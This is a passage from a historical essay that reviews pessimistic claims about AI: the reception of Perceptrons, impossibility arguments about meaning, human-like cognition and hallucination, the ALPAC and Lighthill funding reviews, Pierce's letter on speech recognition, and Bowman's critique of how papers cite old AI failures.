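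Weak hardware explains part of the decline. Symbolic programs suited the digital computers of the time, and the leading symbolic laboratories had most of the access to those machines. Neural networks needed either special equipment or slow simulations, which limited the size of the networks researchers could try. But weak hardware does not explain why nobody could train hidden units at all. The exclusive-or network above has only five weights and two thresholds, so any computer of the 1960s could have handled it.

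By 1969, Rosenblatt's group was the only one of the three still working on neural networks. Until his final years, he was developing Tobermory, a perceptron he hoped would see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday. Differences in the field before and after the book may therefore partly reflect the loss of the field's most energetic advocate.

Research continued but moved closer to psychology and neuroscience. Those who kept working included Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw in Europe; Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan; and Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States. In 1979 Anderson and Geoffrey Hinton organized a small meeting in La Jolla, California, because they felt people were doing similar work without knowing about each other. Some of the participants later formed a research group there, which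 published two influential volumes in 1986.

The group's best-known contribution was back-propagation, the kind of training rule that Hawkins had found missing in 1961. It measures the error at the output and then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed, so that training can adjust the hidden units too. This requires a unit's output to change gradually with its input, rather than jump from off to on at a threshold. Even with this technical obstacle removed, neural networks did not clearly overtake symbolic AI in the citation data until the mid-1990s.

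*Perceptrons* appeared seventeen years before the 1986 volumes. The book cannot explain how the decline began, though Minsky and Papert's earlier campaign may have contributed, but it probably helps explain why the decline lasted so long. Someone choosing a research topic in 1972 may well have heard that Minsky and Papert had settled the matter, and few people were left to disagree. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. By then neural networks were in much the same position as the abandoned Programme B in the worked example.

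In a 1996 article, Olazaran argued that the book came to be read as a general refutation because symbolic AI was on the rise and needed to establish itself as the legitimate approach. His evidence is valuable, but his method limits what he can conclude from it. He follows a school of sociology which holds that technical superiority results from the settling of a scientific controversy and so cannot explain how it was settled. That leaves little room for the explanation Widrow and the SRI researchers gave him, that people left mainly because their networks did not work. On the evidence he collected, the unsolved training problem and ARPA's preference for symbolic AI look like the main causes, and the book looks like a smaller one that mattered mostly after 1969.

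### Learning meaning from text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) is an argument from definitions rather than a mathematical proof. They define "form" as the observable marks or sounds of a language, and "meaning" as the relation between these and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. A system that learns only from form never observes this relation, so they argue that it has no way to learn meaning.

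They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts in and pretends to be one of them. It manages small talk well enough. But when the other person faces a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

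This argument covers only systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller recognized that other training data, such as text with pictures or labels, might teach a system something about meaning. Most leading models now also learn from images, from people's ratings of their answers, or from the results of running code, so a paper that cites the argument as evidence against language models in general applies it too broadly.

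Even for models trained only on text, much depends on how well a good learner could work out the state of the world from what people write about it. Guerzhoy (2024) notes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the history of physics is relevant evidence. Physicists found general laws in limited observations because they preferred some kinds of explanation to others. A learning machine with suitable preferences, known as inductive biases, might also learn to predict physical processes. Whether it could depends on what our universe is like, so definitions alone cannot settle the question.

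Bender and Koller also made a testable prediction. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to continue the words "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they suggested that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Later in 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which had also learned only from text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. One can still say that GPT-3 did not understand the numbers. But then we cannot use Bender and Koller's argument about meaning to predict which tasks a model will fail, and they should not have used it to predict that models would fail at arithmetic.

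### Learning to behave like a human

Also in 2024, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claimed in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to prove that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable in this sense if no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of its size. Guerzhoy's paper is a reply to theirs.

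Their proof involves a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples of situations together with what people did in them. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed length, that behaves appropriately in new situations noticeably more often than chance. The theorem is that no efficient method can do this.

The proof relies on another problem known to be intractable. The input is a source of data, with a guarantee that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to decide which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method that worked on every source of data, she could run it on this one and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve an intractable problem efficiently, so no such method can exist.

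Guerzhoy traces the mistake to the words "every source of data". The proof rules out a method that can learn from every source whose examples a computer can efficiently generate, including sources that scramble their answers with strong encryption. Human behaviour is just one of these sources, and it is highly structured. For instance, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol for the human source in their main text and for an arbitrary source in the formal proof, but they never show that learning from the human source is hard. This does not follow from their proof, because a problem with no efficient general solution can still be easy in particular cases.

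To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step remains the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell light images from dark ones.

One could defend the argument by pointing out that people can carry out complicated algorithms, some of which may be impossible to learn from their inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited memory and usually do long calculations on paper, and that learning may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. The small transformer that learned to multiply from written working is an example.

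Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that they made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than real engineering, so building human-like AI in practice can only be harder. But they also made the task harder by requiring a method that works for every source, so the theorem doesn't show how hard the real task must be. It does correctly show that no efficient learner can succeed at everything, which is much less surprising. Guerzhoy does not claim that human-like AI is possible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

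In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the even broader claim that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can produce will capture. They dismiss rising benchmark scores partly on the grounds that test questions have leaked into training data and that developers optimize for the tests. Those are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but they do not show that success is impossible. A machine also does not have to capture a human being completely to do the same work. Weather is a complex system too, and forecasts are useful although no model captures it exactly. To show that imperfect models limit performance, Landgrebe and Smith would need to establish how accurate a model has to be for each task, and that no machine can reach that accuracy.

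### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that nobody can eliminate them. They define a formal world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function that a computer could calculate. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it fails to give the correct answer to at least one question.

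The proof uses a technique called diagonalization. Suppose we list all possible models, at every stage of training, as h₁, h₂, h₃, … and all questions as q₁, q₂, q₃, …. We define the "correct" answer to q₁ as something other than what h₁ answers, the correct answer to q₂ as something other than what h₂ answers, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. A similar construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

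However, we chose these correct answers by looking at what the models said and picking something else. The theorem shows that for any model there is some imaginable set of truths that it gets wrong, but not that a model must be wrong about chemistry or anything else people actually ask. It also has little to do with language models in particular, since the same argument applies to any program that always gives an answer, including a simple lookup table.

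Xu and colleagues give more concrete examples, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. No model can do this within a realistic time limit when n is large, because at 60 letters there are more than a billion billion strings. This limit is real, but people share it, and a sensible answer from a model would be that the list is too long.

Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and that their main theorem does not apply to models that receive information about the truth in other ways, such as from a database or a search engine. Yet they conclude without these qualifications that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world", reasoning that their formal world is part of the real one. This repeats the mistake in the proof about human-like AI, which is to treat a result about all the functions in a very large class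 as a forecast about the few that matter to us. The result in *Perceptrons* was overextended mostly by its readers, but Xu and colleagues overextended their own.

The theorem does not seem to have discouraged research on hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as an innate limitation rooted in computability. It concludes that researchers should aim to reduce and manage hallucinations rather than eliminate them, and recommends outside sources of information and human oversight. This advice is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from how real models behave, not from diagonalization. The title of another paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), expresses the distinction that matters most to users, between never making an error and hardly ever making one.

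Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reject the claim of inevitability with a simple counterexample. A program with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator could answer whatever these cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would not be very useful. Xu and colleagues' definition requires the one correct answer to every question, while Kalai and colleagues accept an admission of ignorance as valid, so the two papers are not contradicting each other's mathematics. (Three of the four authors of the later paper work at OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products can improve, but anyone can check the counterexample.)

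A third definition is also in use. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it said something true that Wikipedia does not contain. By this definition, a model that never hallucinated could never state a new discovery, so a proof that such hallucinations are unavoidable does not prove that falsehoods are unavoidable.

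### Limits that point to a remedy

Kalai and colleagues also prove a more useful limit, because it identifies what causes the errors. It concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet been trained further to become assistants. They compare producing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Suppose a test consists half of true statements and half of random false ones, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns that statement more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model produces false statements is then at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus two corrections. One is small when there are far more possible false answers than valid ones, and the other is small when the model is well calibrated.

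Birthdays are a good example, because a person's name doesn't reveal the date. Each person has 364 wrong dates (ignoring leap years) and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the first correction is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a perfectly calibrated base model misjudges 30% of the test statements, it must produce false birthdays at least 59% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also estimate the error rate from the training data alone. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

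A model can escape this limit by giving up the calibration that comes from imitating text, for example by learning to say "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training documents. Later training could teach it to do that, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know".

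They propose that each test should state how confident a model must be before it answers, and set the penalty for errors to match. If the required confidence is 90%, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. The proposal will only work if the people who run the most influential benchmarks adopt it, since a few separate tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

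The same paper has a small proof that resembles the one for exclusive-or. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the two words before it. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Its input is "out of" in both cases, so it must give the same probabilities for the next word. If it continues with "her" with probability p and with "his" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − p on the first sentence and p on the second, which averages exactly one half. More training data cannot reduce this error, but a model whose input includes the beginning of the sentence can tell the two cases apart. Lengthening the window is not a good solution, because the amount of data these models need grows exponentially with the number of words in it. The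 limit was a reason to look for a different kind of model, but it gave researchers no reason to stop trying to predict text.

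## Official reviews that cut funding: translation, speech recognition and British AI

An official review of a research field goes to the people who control its funding, so a pessimistic verdict can take effect at once, whereas readers of *Perceptrons* had to decide for themselves how to respond. In 1966 a committee advised the US government on machine translation. In 1969 its chairman attacked speech recognition in a letter to a journal. The letter was not an official review, but he had power over an important laboratory. In 1972 a mathematician reported on AI to the main funder of British university science. These cases are rough natural experiments, because the critics had no power over other people working on the same problems.

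### Machine translation

By 1964 the US Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had been paying for machine translation research for about a decade, much of it on Russian scientific writing. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) puts the government's spending on machine translation up to 1965 at $19.8 million.

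The committee defined machine translation as a computer producing useful text without a human translator or editor. By this standard, nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific writing, and the committee thought that "none is in immediate prospect". In 1962, after eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University had tried to produce useful translations but had to hire people to correct them. Translating this way took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

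Machine translation had looked much more promising in January 1954, when Georgetown and the computer company IBM demonstrated a program that produced clear English sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal." But the demonstration used simple or selected sentences. The committee compared these with four newer systems' translations of an article on space biology, and the newer output was harder to read. One system translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another translated the Russian for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

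The American Institutes for Research also ran an experiment in which it gave readers the same Russian documents in a human translation, in raw output from the Air Force's translation system, and in output corrected by an editor. The table compares the machine versions with the human one.

| Version | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
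| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Machine translation also didn't save much money. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine translation, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelance translators, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. English translations usually have more words than the Russian, so the real gap is a little smaller. The average document spent 109 days in the Air Force's system, while the Service promised 50 pages in 15 days. Correcting the text and reassembling the pages made up 71% of the machine system's cost, so a faster computer would hardly have helped.

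The committee did overstate its case on quality. It had seven editors rank five translations from the Service and five from the Air Force. The main text describes the Service's translations as superior, but according to an appendix, the difference was not statistically significant. The lowest-ranked translation was one of the Air Force's five, but it was a human translator's rough draft.

ALPAC also argued that machine translation wasn't needed. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and the Joint Publications Research Service used only about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in an average month. The committee questioned spending large sums to mechanize an industry of fewer than 5,000 people. This was the weaker part of its argument, because it measured demand at existing prices. One programme that offered free translations received requests for five times as much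 as it could supply. The committee dismissed this because demand for almost anything free is insatiable, but a machine that made translation nearly free would serve that same demand.

The committee was more careful about the technology than its reputation suggests. It thought sudden success very unlikely but did not rule it out. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but said no one knew how soon researchers would have the necessary knowledge. The committee agreed that the work was worth pursuing as science.

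It recommended spending on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, including experiments in translation. It also recommended spending on practical help for human translators, such as the glossaries of technical terms that a computer printed for a West German military agency. In the agency's tests, translators without a glossary needed 66% more time on average, and those with one made a third fewer errors.

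Some people feared that officials would treat the report as a reason to stop supporting computational linguistics as well. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's committee on science policy, therefore added a letter with Pierce's estimate that basic research in the field deserved $2.5 million to $3 million a year, divided among four or five centres. That was more than the roughly $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation. As written, the report proposed spending more on language research and no longer expecting it to produce usable translations soon.

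The distinction was hard to maintain in practice because, as Hutchins (1996) pointed out, most of the funded research on language processing was work on full-scale machine translation, which left little else to protect. The National Science Foundation had supported about a dozen groups under this heading. Nelson (1967), writing about the report in *Science*, found machine translation projects at only a few American institutions and named the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA.

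Later accounts disagree about how much damage the report did. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history of speech research, it effectively ended US government funding for machine translation for over a decade. The translation company Pangeanic says its impact has been exaggerated in some respects, since projects continued at Wayne State University and elsewhere. Nelson's article partly supports Pangeanic's view, because it describes a field that had already shrunk when the report was still new.

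Machine translation remained far from its goal for years. Locke (1975), in *Machine Translation*, still thought that computers were at a disadvantage in everything a good translator has to do because they could not work out meaning. But by then few people had funding to work on the problem, so slow progress was poor evidence that it was hard. Claims that machines had matched human translators were premature even in 2018 and looked reasonable only by 2025, although many people found rough translations useful long before that.

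### Speech recognition

Pierce's letter "Whither Speech Recognition?", published in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in October 1969, described general-purpose speech recognition as far away and special-purpose systems as severely limited. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea, and wrote that most researchers in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

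Pierce's main argument was about how people listen. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a Japanese article that borrows the letter's title, summarizes it with Pierce's example of a noisy train. Native English speakers can follow a conversation there that a fluent foreigner cannot, because they hear very little and constantly guess the rest. Pierce concluded that a machine would need roughly a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English to recognize ordinary speech.

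The systems of the time gave him little reason for optimism. IEEE's slide presentation *Speech Recognition* describes Audrey, a machine Bell Labs built in 1952 to recognize single digits spoken by one person. It was right 97% of the time, so it would get a seven-digit telephone number right only about 80% of the time (0.97⁷). In 1961, a machine called Shoebox could recognize 16 words.

An unfinished reply to Pierce survives in the computer files of John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford University. The writer conceded that people leave out many sounds when they speak, that transcribing speech often requires understanding it, and that experiments in the field were often obscure. But the writer argued that someone giving a computer spoken commands can sensibly say only certain things at each point, and that the computer can use this knowledge as a human listener would. Researchers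 could add better methods for handling meaning as they became available. Existing programs recognized 100 words with 95% accuracy, which the writer thought was not good enough. With a computer ten times as powerful and a few more years' work, the writer thought, voice control might become economically useful for limited purposes.

According to Furui, Pierce's criticism led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research. The work resumed some years later under Fumitada Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Pierce may not have needed the letter to persuade anyone at Bell Labs, because he was a director there. The reply in McCarthy's files dates from November 1969, only a month after the letter, and its writer already accused Pierce of killing speech work at Bell Labs.

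Pierce had no such power elsewhere. NTT continued the speech research it had begun in the late 1960s. In 1971 ARPA, the defence agency that had favoured symbolic AI, began a five-year, $15 million speech programme. At $3 million a year, this was more than the government had been spending on machine translation before ALPAC's report. By 1972 IBM had its own speech group, which received no ARPA money.

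Before ARPA committed itself, a study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University worked out what the programme should achieve. The group thought the original goal, a vocabulary of 10,000 words over the telephone by 1973, was out of reach. It proposed 1,000 words by 1976, spoken in a quiet room by cooperative people using an artificial grammar, with the system misunderstanding fewer than 10% of the sentences. It also called for public data so that outsiders could compare the systems. KubeDojo attributes this caution to Pierce's criticism, which would mean that he helped to improve research he wanted to discourage. That is plausible, though the passages KubeDojo quotes from the group's report do not mention him.

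Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met the target in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood 95% of the sentences. Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, understood 74%, and systems from two outside contractors understood 44% and 24%. But Harpy took 80 times as long to process a sentence as a person took to say it, and each sentence cost about $5. Pierce was therefore right about the economics in the 1970s, and the hope in the reply that voice control might pay within a few years was too optimistic. ARPA did not immediately fund a successor, and large-scale government support returned only in the mid-1980s.

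Most of the ARPA contractors relied on rules written by experts. IBM's group, led by Frederick Jelinek, instead looked for the words that made the following product as large as possible:

P(words) × P(sounds | words)

The first factor is the probability that someone would say those words, and the second is the probability of the recorded sounds if they did. For example, "the mail is late" and "the male is late" sound the same, so the second factor can't tell them apart. If the first sentence is 50 times as common in English, the system chooses it. IBM estimated such probabilities from large amounts of data. The first factor supplies some of the expectations that Pierce thought a listener needs, without requiring the machine to understand the sentence.

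This statistical approach became standard in the 1980s. By 1997 people could buy a $695 dictation program that recognized a vocabulary of 23,000 words at 100 words a minute, after 45 minutes of training on the user's voice. It still made mistakes that needed correcting, but it was much closer to the general phonetic typewriter that Pierce had called impossible without human-like intelligence. Pierce was right that recognition depends on expectations about language, but he overestimated how much intelligence it takes to have useful ones.

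Predictions from inside the field were not very reliable either. After twenty years of research, Furui was asked how long human-level speech recognition would take and requested another twenty years. Twenty-five years later, in 2015, many systems were useful, but Furui thought they were still far from human performance. The article recommends going back to Pierce's letter, because people use intonation, context and knowledge of the topic in ways that systems of that time mostly did not.

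### British AI

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow, wrote the British review. Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, had asked him for an independent opinion to help the council decide on requests for AI funding. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill describes his review as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. He later charged the council for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

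Lighthill divided the field into categories A, B and C. A was advanced automation, where programs had a definite practical job, and C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. B, the "bridge" between them, included attempts to build general-purpose robots. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he thought factory automation had brought tangible gains and computers had helped psychology and neurology, but he was far more dismissive of research into AI for its own sake.

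One of Lighthill's main technical arguments was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program searches for a proof by trying sequences of steps, with ten choices at each step. There are 100 sequences of two steps and a million of six, so a computer 1,000 times as fast can look only three steps further ahead. Lighthill thought this had cancelled the benefit of faster computers in theorem proving, which was part of his automation category.

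The argument is sound if a program searches blindly, but much weaker if it knows enough to ignore most of the choices. With two plausible choices at each step instead of ten, a computer that can try a million sequences can look 20 steps ahead instead of six. Harpy succeeded in 1976 by narrowing its search in a similar way. Lighthill accepted part of this, because he believed that good results depended on detailed knowledge of a particular subject, but he doubted programs meant to be general. He praised Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which followed English instructions about a simulated world of toy blocks, but added that "One swallow does not make a summer".

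The council published his report in 1973 along with comments from other researchers. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, broadly agreed with the conclusions. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh also thought AI's main justification was what it could reveal about human thought, though he wanted more emphasis on the mind's software and less on its hardware. Donald Michie, who led a large AI group at Edinburgh, objected strongly. He considered Lighthill unqualified, too hasty and unwilling to consult enough experts, especially abroad.

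Lighthill's acknowledgements weaken the last complaint a little, since the roughly fifty names include Michie, McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and several other Americans. But the list doesn't show how seriously he took their work, and McCarthy notes in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill referred to many authors but to no specific papers. McCarthy also thought that anyone who took the three categories seriously would immediately lose touch with most AI researchers. Michie, at least, should have found the categories familiar, because he had drawn a very similar map in his own 1965 report to the council, with a question mark on the bridge category.

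McCarthy and Michie also faced Lighthill in a televised debate at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill had argued that if the bridge work were any good, it would have had more practical success by then. McCarthy answered that after a hundred years of study, nobody fully understood turbulence in fluids, a problem in Lighthill's own field. Lighthill astonished him by replying that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy later wrote that other specialists in the field had not given up and had made considerable advances. He regretted that the BBC cut the exchange, because it would have helped viewers judge how readily Lighthill gave up on a science.

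Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, suggests that this attitude reflected Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. On this reading, his harsh judgement of the bridge category came partly from that belief, and better experimental results might not have changed his verdict. Even so, he may have underestimated Michie's practical side. Michie had helped start a company to sell software for POP-2, a programming language his department had developed, and Agar asks whether Lighthill knew about this or ignored it.

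Agar also found that the council had given Lighthill preliminary guidance before he wrote his supposedly independent report. The council was worried about costs. At Edinburgh, other departments resented the AI researchers for their publicity and light teaching duties, and Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory both left after disputes. A critical report from an eminent outsider would be convenient for a funder that already had doubts.

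American researchers wrote to Flowers to try to limit the damage. Nils Nilsson and ten others sent a letter in May 1973, and Charles Rosen, a former perceptron researcher whose group had built the robot Shakey, sent another a few weeks later. A preface to the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) on a website about the history of British computing describes a loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost a decade, until the Alvey programme, a large government effort in advanced computing.

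AI research at Edinburgh survived, but participants disagreed about its condition. In October 1982, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a significant upgrade of the university's AI staff and facilities, even though Needham had supported Lighthill's conclusions nine years earlier. Lighthill responded that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by allowing the university to reorganize the work and sideline Michie. The two assessments may both be partly right, since a group can work well together and still lack people and equipment. But Lighthill was not neutral, because he was defending his own record.

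### Broken promises or pessimism?

Defenders of the critics often argue that researchers brought the cuts on themselves by promising too much. Optimists had certainly raised expectations, for example with the Georgetown demonstration and Herbert Simon's early forecasts about AI. Funders who had paid for years without getting what they expected had reason to be impatient even without a review.

ALPAC's spending figures offer some support for this explanation. The Air Force, the largest single sponsor of machine translation, cut its annual spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. Its spending rose to $2 million in 1964, the year its translation system came into full operation, then fell to $680,000 in 1965. The last CIA payment to Georgetown that the committee lists dates from March 1963. Funding was falling in several places well before the committee reported. But it was uneven,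 and the National Science Foundation was still making new grants of $200,000 or more in 1964 and 1965.

In Britain, too, the funder's doubts came before the review. ARPA's speech programme fits the explanation less well. Its researchers promised little and one group kept the promise, but the programme's funding still ended in 1976. AI has also had downturns without a famous review. *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, part of a later debate about Lighthill, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 1990 on slow growth and big cutbacks in the American AI industry.

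The reviews still had some effect. A funder that has lost patience with a field may only reduce its budget, but an authoritative report gives it a respectable reason to go further. The effect also depends on how many funders follow the same advice. ALPAC advised all three of the main US sponsors of machine translation at once, and Lighthill advised the main source of money for British university research. Pierce's letter stopped speech recognition work at one company, while ARPA, IBM and NTT carried on. Speech recognition had the shortest interruption of the three fields, as models of independent research groups would lead one to expect. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of independent funders from other causes, and speech recognition may simply have been the easier problem.

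### What research was lost?

All three judgements were largely right about the following decade. Machine translation of ordinary scientific text did not become good, speech recognition remained uneconomical, and nobody built a general-purpose robot. The claims with no time limit have been less accurate. Speech recognition became useful without human-like intelligence, and today a single language model can translate, write programs and solve puzzles, the kind of generality Lighthill doubted.

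The methods that eventually worked were mostly different from those the critics had seen. Hand-written rules gave way to statistical models in the 1980s and to large neural networks after 2010. Most of ARPA's contractors were not working on the successful approach, but its programme did support an early version of it. Harpy took its basic design from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system in which James Baker, who later worked with the IBM group, had represented speech as a network of states with probabilities. This history weakens a possible defence of Pierce, that he was right about the methods of his time and that more money for them would have bought more of the same failures.

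Showing that a review caused a loss would require comparing similar groups, some of which lost their funding for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Bell Labs comes close because, as far as speech recognition was concerned, Pierce held his position there by chance. Its researchers stopped working on speech recognition for some years while those at IBM and NTT continued. By 1995 AT&T, which then owned Bell Labs, was competing with other leading groups in a US evaluation of systems that answered spoken questions about air travel. The halt therefore did not keep the company out of the field permanently, but we can't tell what its researchers might have discovered in those years, or whether others found the same things anyway.

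Lighthill had authority only over British funding, so one could check whether British groups fell behind American ones after 1973, but this comparison is less informative. ARPA had far more money to begin with, and its priorities changed during the same period. Edinburgh's internal conflicts might also have damaged its work even if Lighthill had written a favourable report.

For machine translation, we can at least estimate how long the funding cut would have had to delay success to cost more than it saved. Suppose the government had continued to spend $2 million a year for another 15 years, or $30 million in total. ALPAC estimated that the country spent about $22 million a year on translation. If a successful machine halved that cost, it would save $11 million a year, so the extra research would have had to bring success forward by almost three years to pay for itself, or longer if we count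 interest. That is a lot to expect from methods that later researchers abandoned, so the committee's advice looks reasonable. But if cheap translation had led people to use much more of it, and the benefit had been five times as large, bringing success forward by less than seven months would have been enough.

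## How research papers describe the failures of AI systems

Researchers usually form their views of what AI systems cannot do from other papers, often from one sentence that cites an older result. If that sentence omits which system failed and when, readers may mistake a true finding about an old model for a fact about current ones.

### Old results and old models

In his paper on underclaiming, Bowman collected cases of this from natural language processing. One concerns a 2017 paper by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who wrote a simple program to insert distracting sentences into the passages of a standard reading test. People could still answer the questions, but many of the best systems failed. The paper lowered researchers' expectations and led to much useful work on the weaknesses of neural networks.

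Newer systems soon did better. The scores below are out of 100, with partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

| System | Year | Original passages | Altered passages (harder set) | Altered passages (easier set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Yet other papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described the latest systems. An award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen used it to support a claim about how "current deep learning systems" behave on unfamiliar data. The claim may well have been right, since XLNet still lost 20 points on the harder set. But the 2017 system had lost 42, so anyone who followed the citation would have got an outdated idea of how bad the problem was.

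Many authors also run their own tests on old models. Bowman randomly sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a major conference in 2021. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper's publication was nearly three years, compared with two years at another conference later in 2021.

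Researchers who analyzed BERT could usually have run the same analysis on newer models such as DeBERTa, which worked in nearly the same way. Careful analysis takes time, and there are good reasons to study a model that others have already examined, but the newer models could perform much better. In one test of common sense, a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big." BERT did slightly worse than chance, and DeBERTa got 96% right.

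### Stretched arguments and adversarial tests

Bender and Koller's argument that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone also changed as other authors repeated it. Utama and colleagues cited it in 2020 as showing that language models succeed by exploiting biased patterns in the data, although it is about the definition of meaning, not how models perform on particular tasks. In 2021, Jang and Lukasiewicz cited it as showing that learning meaning from text alone is impossible, then proposed a new way of training language models on text alone. If the argument is correct, models trained this way still can't learn meaning.

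Bowman's remaining cases involve adversarial test sets, which consist of examples chosen because some model gets them wrong. Scores on these sets can mislead. Suppose two models each answer 90 of the same 100 questions correctly, and five of their ten errors are the same. On a test made of the ten questions the first model missed, it scores 0% and the second scores 50%. A test made of the second model's errors reverses the result, and neither test shows that both models answer 90% of the original questions correctly.

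Even a careful person could score zero on an adversarial test. Many questions about language have debatable answers, so that person will sometimes disagree with the majority, and the test could consist only of questions where they do. Talmor and colleagues (2020) still cited results from an adversarial test as evidence that language models ignore negation. In his talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman recommends using adversarial examples to analyse models and perhaps to train them. For measuring ability, he prefers a smaller test that represents the task properly.

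### How strong is this evidence?

These cases show that even prominent papers sometimes describe failures misleadingly, but not how often this happens. Bowman looked for misuses of Jia and Liang's result among highly cited papers and did not count how many papers had used it correctly. His sample of ten is also small. If a quarter of all such papers had studied newer models, a random sample of ten would still have missed all of them about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). All the cases come from one field, and he chose most of them to illustrate his point.

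Bowman doesn't identify a project that wasted time on an already-solved problem or show that anyone abandoned a promising approach because of a misleading citation.

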